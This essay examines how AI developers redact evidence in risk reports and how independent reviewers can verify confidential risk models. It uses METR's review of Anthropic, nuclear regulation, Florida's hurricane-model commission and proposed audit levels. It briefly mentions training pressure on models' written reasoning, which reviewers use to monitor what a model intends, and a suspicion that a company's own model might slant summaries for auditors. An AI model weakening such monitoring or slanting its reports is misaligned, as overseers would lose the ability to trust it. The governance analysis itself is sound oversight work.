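A strict materiality test asks only whether a withheld passage would change the decision, so it misses the combined effect of several redactions. The developer should also disclose whether each passage supports or weakens the report's conclusion. A statement such as "We have removed three examples, and they make our safeguards look weaker" gives an attacker almost no useful information. If all of a report's redactions point the same way, readers should discount its conclusion somewhat, even if no single redaction matters much.

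### Withholding evidence that could speed up rivals

In November METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff had spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

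METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

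Much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. Readers who can't see that evidence therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Readers would lose little if the redactions covered only simple facts, such as the date of a test, because a reviewer can vouch for those.

Cotra (2026) had argued against this outcome six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. Cotra wrote that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and make the difficult judgements themselves.

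Besides protecting trade secrets and hazardous information, a third reason for secrecy is that publication could accelerate AI development. The supposed harm is that rivals will build more powerful AI models sooner, leaving everyone less time to make them safe. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should take this seriously. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down. Publishing ways to speed up research would work against that.

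Withholding information because it could help others accelerate always coincides with the company's commercial interest. A developer that cared only about staying ahead would redact the same passages as one that cared only about safety. Anthropic gives both reasons in one sentence of a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, calling the information highly commercially sensitive and likely to help others accelerate. It is fairer to say that the two reasons overlap than to call one a pretext for the other, but an outsider can't tell how much each one influences a redaction.

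The acceleration ground for redaction also gets stronger as the danger grows. If AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, the details are already valuable to rivals. They are more valuable if the speed has increased fivefold, but the public also has a greater need to know them. A developer that applies this ground consistently will therefore publish less as the evidence becomes more alarming.

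Whether to redact a passage also depends on what a rival would do differently after reading it. A description of a more efficient training method would let rivals copy it, so the case for withholding it is strong. A list of bottlenecks is a harder case, because rivals may use it to decide where to invest. Rivals can't learn how to match Anthropic's research speedup from a figure for its size, though the figure might frighten them into trying. Developers ought to want rivals to copy some things, such as safety practices. According to Cotra, companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult.

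Techniques also lose their value to rivals who catch up or find better ones. Any redaction made to keep a technique from rivals should therefore expire quickly, perhaps after six months, unless a senior manager signs a new justification.

### Who counts as a rival?

The acceleration argument applies only to readers who would use the information to build AI or pass it to someone who would. Members of Parliament are not obviously among them. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and asked for the full version.

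Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

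Byrne has the better argument. A reading room can address the risk of a committee leaking the data, and a technical adviser can help members who have trouble interpreting it. White didn't explain why such measures wouldn't work. When a developer withholds information from a public body to keep it from competitors, it should have to explain how a competitor would get the information from that body.

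### True but unhelpful substitutes

On the same day as its assessment, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the AI models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that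 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was true if Anthropic's best guess was right, but readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. In the ransomware example, this would be like describing an estimate of €14.8 million as "below our limit of €15 million". Whoever withholds a number should therefore use the substitute text to tell readers how close the number is to any relevant threshold.

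This conflicts with the aim of hiding the number. If the multiplier is 1.74, "just below 1.75" reveals it, whereas "well below 1.75" could mean 1.2 or 1.5. A developer therefore reveals the most when it is closest to its limit. It should accept this, because readers also have the best reason to want the number then.

### What a reviewer's word is worth

Anthropic invited METR, agreed the terms of its access and could redact what METR wrote. In October it could also have vetoed the whole review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions. During the longer investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed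 their work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

Money seems to be less of a problem. METR takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their AI models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it can't do this kind of work without access, and the companies decide who gets it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR arguably meets the financial part of that standard better than the operational part.

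A rough calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a redacted report hides something that would overturn its conclusion. A reviewer with full access would find and report such a problem 60% of the time, and never raises a false alarm. If she reports no problem, the chance that there is one falls to

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

If the reviewer reports only half of the problems she finds because she hopes to be invited back, a clean review lowers the chance only to 15%. If the developer quietly tries three equally good reviewers and publishes the most favourable review, the chance is still 16%, so readers learn very little from that review.

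If there is only one reviewer, giving the developer a veto over publication doesn't make a published clean review less informative, since the developer has no reason to suppress a clean review. But when no review appears, readers can't tell whether the developer didn't ask for one or vetoed one it didn't like. Announcing each engagement before it starts would largely solve this, and would also make it hard to try several reviewers in secret. Anthropic has moved towards this by naming METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators.

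METR's record is the best argument that a review on these terms is still better than none. In 2025 Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the AI models' written reasoning, which reviewers use as evidence of what a model is trying to do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version lists 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the others.

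The later reviews also contain findings that Anthropic must have disliked publishing, such as the inadequate evidence in May, the withheld examples in October and the 1.97 in November. A reviewer who only wanted to be invited back would probably have left them out. Their inclusion is decent evidence that METR is independent, but not that other reviewers are. A developer that disliked METR's findings could choose a friendlier organisation next time, and readers who can't see the evidence would struggle to tell the difference. Cotra uses this point to argue for publishing evidence, which lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators.

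A review can also reassure people more than it should. The developer could truthfully have described the report whose evidence METR found inadequate as "independently reviewed by METR." To limit this risk, the developer should have to print the reviewer's own summary, including any disagreement and the redaction statement, at the front of the report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them if it would not have been available otherwise. That seems right for a voluntary arrangement, since Anthropic could have refused to give anyone access. Mowshowitz also thinks that the US Congress should subpoena the company to see the full version. Under a subpoena, Anthropic would not choose who reads the evidence or set the terms of access.

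## Letting reviewers rerun a model they cannot take away

A subpoena would give Congress its own copy of Anthropic's evidence, but reviewers can often check a risk model without keeping a copy. They can read it in a secure room, for example, or have the developer run it in front of them. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Checking it allows | What could leak | Main cost | How a developer could still mislead the reviewer |
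|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy held by a regulator | Tracing, recalculation and, if the evidence comes with it, re-estimation | Everything, through a break-in or a careless official | Secure storage, and staff who can use the copy | Send a tidied copy that nobody used for the decision |
| Secure reading room | Tracing and re-estimation, but only as much recalculation as she can do in the room | Whatever she remembers or writes down | Travel, escorts and the developer's staff time | Leave documents out, or bury the important one among thousands |
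| Supervised rerun at the developer | Recalculation, with her own inputs if the developer permits it | The results, and any code on the screen | A few days for both sides | Run a version prepared for the visit |
| Sealed hardware | Recalculation | Whatever she can infer from the results | Specialist engineering | Load false inputs |
| Independent rebuild from shared evidence | Re-estimation and a test of the structure | The evidence, but not the risk model | A second team, probably for months | Share only the evidence that suits it |

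The full copy is the most useful to a reviewer, because a regulator who has one can return to it years later or compare it with other developers' risk models. But a single break-in at the regulator could expose every developer's risk models. A sensible compromise is for the regulator to hold everything except the hazardous passages, which its staff would read at the developer's premises.

A hash can prevent some of the tricks in the last column. If the developer sends the regulator the hash of its file on the day of the decision, a reviewer who later receives a tidied copy, or watches a version prepared for her visit, will find that its hash doesn't match the one the regulator holds. The hash reveals practically nothing about the file, so the developer risks very little by sending it. But it can't show that the inputs were true or that the developer handed over all the evidence.

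Charnock and colleagues list security controls that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a visitor opens, and rooms where visitors read documents under escort. They had in mind evaluators who test AI models and could do real damage with their access, for instance by using a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone who reviews only the risk model doesn't need that access. Charnock and colleagues also worry that supervising visitors takes time that staff may not have, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Both concerns apply to reviewers of risk models too.

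### Sealed hardware

A secure enclave is part of a processor that hides data even from the computer's owner. The developer would load its risk model into the enclave, the reviewer would load her test inputs, and neither would see the other's material. The reviewer would get the results and a signed record of which program had run. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs.

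Sealed hardware is the least proven of the five arrangements. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that such tools would probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. One practical limit they mention, from 2024 work on enclaves, is that all parties must be online at the same time.

These limits matter less for a risk model than for an AI model. Running a leading AI model takes a lot of specialised hardware, but an ordinary laptop can run the ransomware simulation. Developers could therefore try sealed review on their risk models first, at little cost.

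A small risk model is hard to hide from someone who can run it, though. Suppose the enclave conceals only the success multiplier and reports only whether the estimate exceeds €15 million, but the reviewer can change the number of attempts. A "yes" with 400 attempts means the multiplier is above 1.75, and a "yes" with 600 means it is above 1.5. Each well-chosen run halves the remaining range, so seven runs would narrow a range of 1.1 to 2.4 to one about 0.01 wide. The developer could allow fewer runs, but then the reviewer could check less. It makes more sense to let the reviewer see the multiplier under a duty of confidentiality and use the enclave to stop her, or anyone who hacks her computer, from copying the whole file.

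The signed record also covers only the program, not whether its inputs are correct. If the developer loads a multiplier of 1.3 instead of the panel's 1.6, the enclave will return €6 million with a valid signature.

### The nuclear archive and the nuclear summary

In American nuclear regulation, a plant's owner sends the regulator a summary of its risk assessment and keeps the full record at the plant. The owner first builds a general risk assessment, which qualified reviewers compare with an industry standard. They list their findings, and the owner can have an independent team confirm that it has dealt with them. When the owner wants permission for a change, such as testing some equipment less often, it adapts the assessment to that change and submits a summary. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review the summary and can ask for or audit the full record. Position C.4 of Regulatory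 Guide 1.200 sets out what belongs in each record.

| Subject | Archive kept by the owner | Summary submitted to the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| The general assessment | Documentation that is legible, retrievable and detailed enough for NRC staff to understand the basis for the results | Changes to the plant that the assessment doesn't yet include, and why they don't affect the results |
| Meeting the standard | How the owner determined that the assessment was acceptable | Evidence that the relevant parts meet the standard, a justification for any unmet requirement, and any parts less detailed or realistic than the application needs |
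| Peer review | All the results, and how the owner resolved them | How the owner resolved the findings that matter for this application |
| This application | Its effect on the plant, the method, the adapted assessment, the calculation and results, the accidents covered, the parts of the assessment used, and the comparison with the acceptance guidelines | A summary of the method and of how the owner adapted the assessment, plus the key assumptions and the peer reviewers' opinion of them |
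| Updates | The procedure for updates, and their history | Major upgrades, with their peer review results |
| New methods | Equations, data, assumptions, limitations and reviews | How the owner is handling any open findings, or the full documentation if nobody has peer reviewed the method |

(Even this guide has a broken trail. For the documentation of the general assessment, it refers readers to position C.1.3, which is about the level of detail. The documentation requirements are in C.1.2.12.)

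When the owner leaves out a change to the plant or misses a requirement, the guide calls for a sensitivity study to show that the omission doesn't matter. An AI developer that left out attackers drawn in by AI would have to do the same.

The last row of the table matters most for AI. Owners can submit a short summary because most of their methods are established and others have already reviewed them. Hardly any AI risk modelling methods are established and reviewed, so a developer following the same rule would have to send the regulator nearly everything. It could send less as its methods passed review, which would give it a good reason to have them reviewed.

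The NRC can also leave the archive with the owner because it can inspect the archive and refuse the change. An agency without those powers should ask for a copy.

### Florida's hurricane models

Florida's insurers use private computer models of hurricane damage to justify what they charge homeowners. In 1995 the state created a commission to decide which models are reliable enough. The modelling companies wouldn't reveal their trade secrets at its public meetings, which competitors attend, but they were willing to reveal everything if the information stayed confidential and under their control. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) sets out the resulting procedure:

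1. The company submits a document that explains how its model meets each standard. The final version is public, so it describes any secret evidence only in general terms.
2. A "Professional Team" of specialists in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing looks for gaps and sends the company detailed questions.
3. The team visits the company, examines its data and code, and supervises live runs of the model. The live runs are meant to stop the company from recalibrating the model just to get desirable results. The team's visit to Moody's took four days, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025).
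4. The team gives the company a draft report at the end of the visit. The company can point out factual errors and remove trade secrets. If the team doubts that a passage is really secret, the passage goes into a sealed envelope.
5. The commission meets in closed session, where staff open the envelope and the company presents its secrets. The company hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them before anyone leaves the room.
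6. The commission returns to public session and votes on the standards. A model that fails to win a majority on any one of them fails altogether.

The section of the Florida Statutes titled *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025) requires the commission to record the whole closed session. The recording is exempt from public records requests, but it preserves what the company told the commission in case anyone later disputes it.

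The documentation requirements are stricter than any that AI developers face. The company must write the documentation separately from the code, and emails and slides don't count. It must keep a table of every change since the last accepted version, flowcharts of how data moves between components and between people, and a list of outside software and data with versions and dates. For the parts it has changed, it must list every equation and match each term to a variable name in the code. The code needs enough comments for an engineer who has never seen it to follow the logic. Software must fill in nearly all the required forms, so people have few chances to change a number by hand.

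The 2025 edition adds two computing standards. One requires "code dives", in which the company traces a requirement from the written description through the design and code to the tests. The other requires a policy on using AI to write the model's software, including how the company checks for errors.

Companies tolerate all this because the commission controls access to a market. To justify their rates for hurricane losses, insurers must use methods the commission has accepted, and they may not adjust an accepted model. No AI developer needs to have its risk model accepted before selling its AI model, so developers have much less reason to admit a team like Florida's.

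### What goes wrong in Florida

On 1 November 2025 five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology, computer systems and insurance finance. The Professional Team covers most of these subjects, but it has no vote. It verifies information, and the rules bar it from judging whether a model or any part of one is appropriate. That judgment is left to the commissioners, who understand the model less well than the team does and may lack the expertise to make it.

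The commissioners may also not see everything, because a company leaves out of the closed session anything its contract with a supplier prevents it from disclosing. Under the same exception, an AI developer could buy its attack data from a security firm, agree to keep the data confidential, and then tell the deciding body that it can't share the data. A standard for AI should require developers to obtain the right to show purchased data to reviewers.

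The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards. This is understandable, since nobody can wait centuries to see whether the predicted losses occur, but acceptance therefore guarantees little more than compliance. The procedure is also slow. Companies have until November 2026 to apply under the 2025 standards, the commission plans to vote between May and July 2027, and an acceptance lasts until November 2029. AI models could go through several generations in that time.

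Confidential review hasn't satisfied everyone excluded from it either. In 2010 the *Sarasota Herald-Tribune* attacked the models in a series of articles. St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, wrote that one modelling company, RMS, had done more damage to the finances of American property insurance than Hurricane Katrina. JLC's *Insurance Industry Relies on Flawed Models to Set Rates* summarises the newspaper's complaint that the models are full of errors and guesswork, and that the one agency that knows something about how they work must keep the details confidential.

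Florida's best answer to this complaint is a public model. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* requires home insurers to provide data on their losses and the properties they insure within 30 days of a written request from the state insurance office or a centre at Florida International University. Researchers use the data to maintain the public hurricane model, which the same commission had to approve. FPHLM's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the model with commercial "black boxes" and offers it to regulators as a baseline for reviewing insurers' rates.

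Unlike the version in the table, this independent rebuild uses evidence from insurers, so the companies whose models are under review can't select it. For AI-assisted ransomware, a government could require insurers and security firms to supply incident data, and use it to build a public risk model. Only the developer could supply the share of attempts that use its AI model, but outsiders could estimate most of the other inputs.

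### Assurance levels for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone can't create well-founded trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want outside auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal but also know the practical problems better than most.

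The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and look at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

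At a low level, an auditor of the ransomware model might accept the developer's list of the seven experts' answers. At a higher level, she would contact the experts. At the highest, she would also need a way to rule out an earlier panel whose answers the developer disliked.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the inner workings of AI models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the scope and level of the audit. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material on site to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The paper also suggests that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. That seems risky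 if the company's own model writes the summary, since an auditor who suspects the company or its model has little reason to trust the summary.

Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold, much like an entry in the assumption register.

METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic later in 2026 partly met AAL-2, because METR's staff worked with internal data and interviewed employees. But it covered one question rather than the whole company, and Anthropic dropped the check on how computing power was allocated, a subject on the paper's list.

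### The reviewer's minimum rights

Under any of these arrangements, a reviewer must be able to change the inputs, see intermediate results, question the authors, keep notes and publish a conclusion. If she lacks even one of these rights, a developer can easily mislead her or suppress her findings.

A reviewer who only watches a run cannot tell whether the program would print "€12 million" for any inputs. If she can enter her own values, she can try some for which she already knows the answer. A multiplier of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so with no added attacks the estimate should be zero. Doubling the cost per attack should double the estimate. She should choose the values on the day of the review, so that nobody can prepare for them.

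Florida's commission also gives every company the same imaginary buildings to run through its model. One is a single-storey wooden house built in 1989, insured for $100,000, with deductibles from zero to $10,000. A larger deductible should always lower the insurer's loss. An AI regulator could likewise give every developer the same imaginary gang and victim, and would learn a lot from how their answers differ.

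Intermediate results take little work to provide. The commission's glossary describes a switch, commonly used in testing, that makes a program output its results at each stage. A developer that builds such a switch into its risk model from the start can turn it on for any reviewer.

Reviewers also need to talk to people, because documents rarely explain everything. In Florida, the employee responsible for each part of the model, or a stand-in, has to be available during the visit, and the team interviews staff who use the software. Reviewers of an AI risk model should also be able to question the expert panel, preferably without the developer in the room. If an expert lowered her answer after the discussion, she may be the only person who can say whether an argument persuaded her or she got tired of disagreeing.

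Florida's rules on notes protect secrets well but are bad for reviewers. Reviewers can write in workbooks supplied by the state. The company then reads the workbooks and removes any pages containing trade secrets, and those pages stay in a sealed envelope until the closed session. Everyone also has to confirm that they have deleted the secret material and digital notes from their computers and emptied the recycle bin. As a result, the company learns what the reviewers were thinking, and the reviewers have to finish their report without some of their notes. It would be better for an independent custodian to keep the notes encrypted, so that the developer can't read them but reviewers can return to them. Reviewers will need them when the next version of the risk model arrives.

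The right to publish matters most, and Florida's rules protect it well. The company can remove secrets from the report, but each removal must be marked. If the two sides can't agree on a fact, the team's version stays in, introduced by the words "In the opinion of the Professional Team". Disputed passages go to the commission in the envelope, so the members who vote can still read what the company hides from the public. An AI developer that wants to remove a passage from a reviewer's report should have to send that passage to the regulator.

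### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Florida's State Board of Administration, not the companies under review, recruits the members of the Professional Team. It signs a contract with each of them and considers conflicts of interest when it selects them. The commissioners receive only expenses, but several have a stake in the results, including the head of Citizens Property Insurance Corporation and the official who runs the state's hurricane catastrophe fund. An actuary from a private insurer also has a seat. These members know how insurers use the models, but they may also prefer particular answers. The state's insurance consumer advocate has a seat too, which offsets this a little.

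In the nuclear industry, groups of reactor owners have helped develop and run the peer reviews. This works tolerably because the NRC can audit the results, and it would work poorly for AI until a regulator can do the same.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with AI companies, and that people who move between the two, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors, and for a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

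The simplest alternative is probably a levy. Each large AI developer would pay a fixed sum to a public body, which would choose and pay the reviewers. A reviewer who found that the multiplier should be 1.9 instead of 1.6 would then not risk losing a fee from the developer. The body would also need the power to require developers to give reviewers access.

Long cooling-off periods are harder to justify while so few people can do this work. A two-year ban on reviewing a former employer would be reasonable, but a ban on reviewing any AI company might leave no reviewers. Because the field is small, Florida lets the same reviewers see the secrets of competing companies. Its team has eleven members, and the commission accepted models from six organisations under the 2023 standards. Reviewers may not discuss one company's model while reviewing another's, and theft of a trade secret is a felony in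 Florida. Reviewers who have seen how several companies handle the same problem are also more likely to notice when one handles it strangely.
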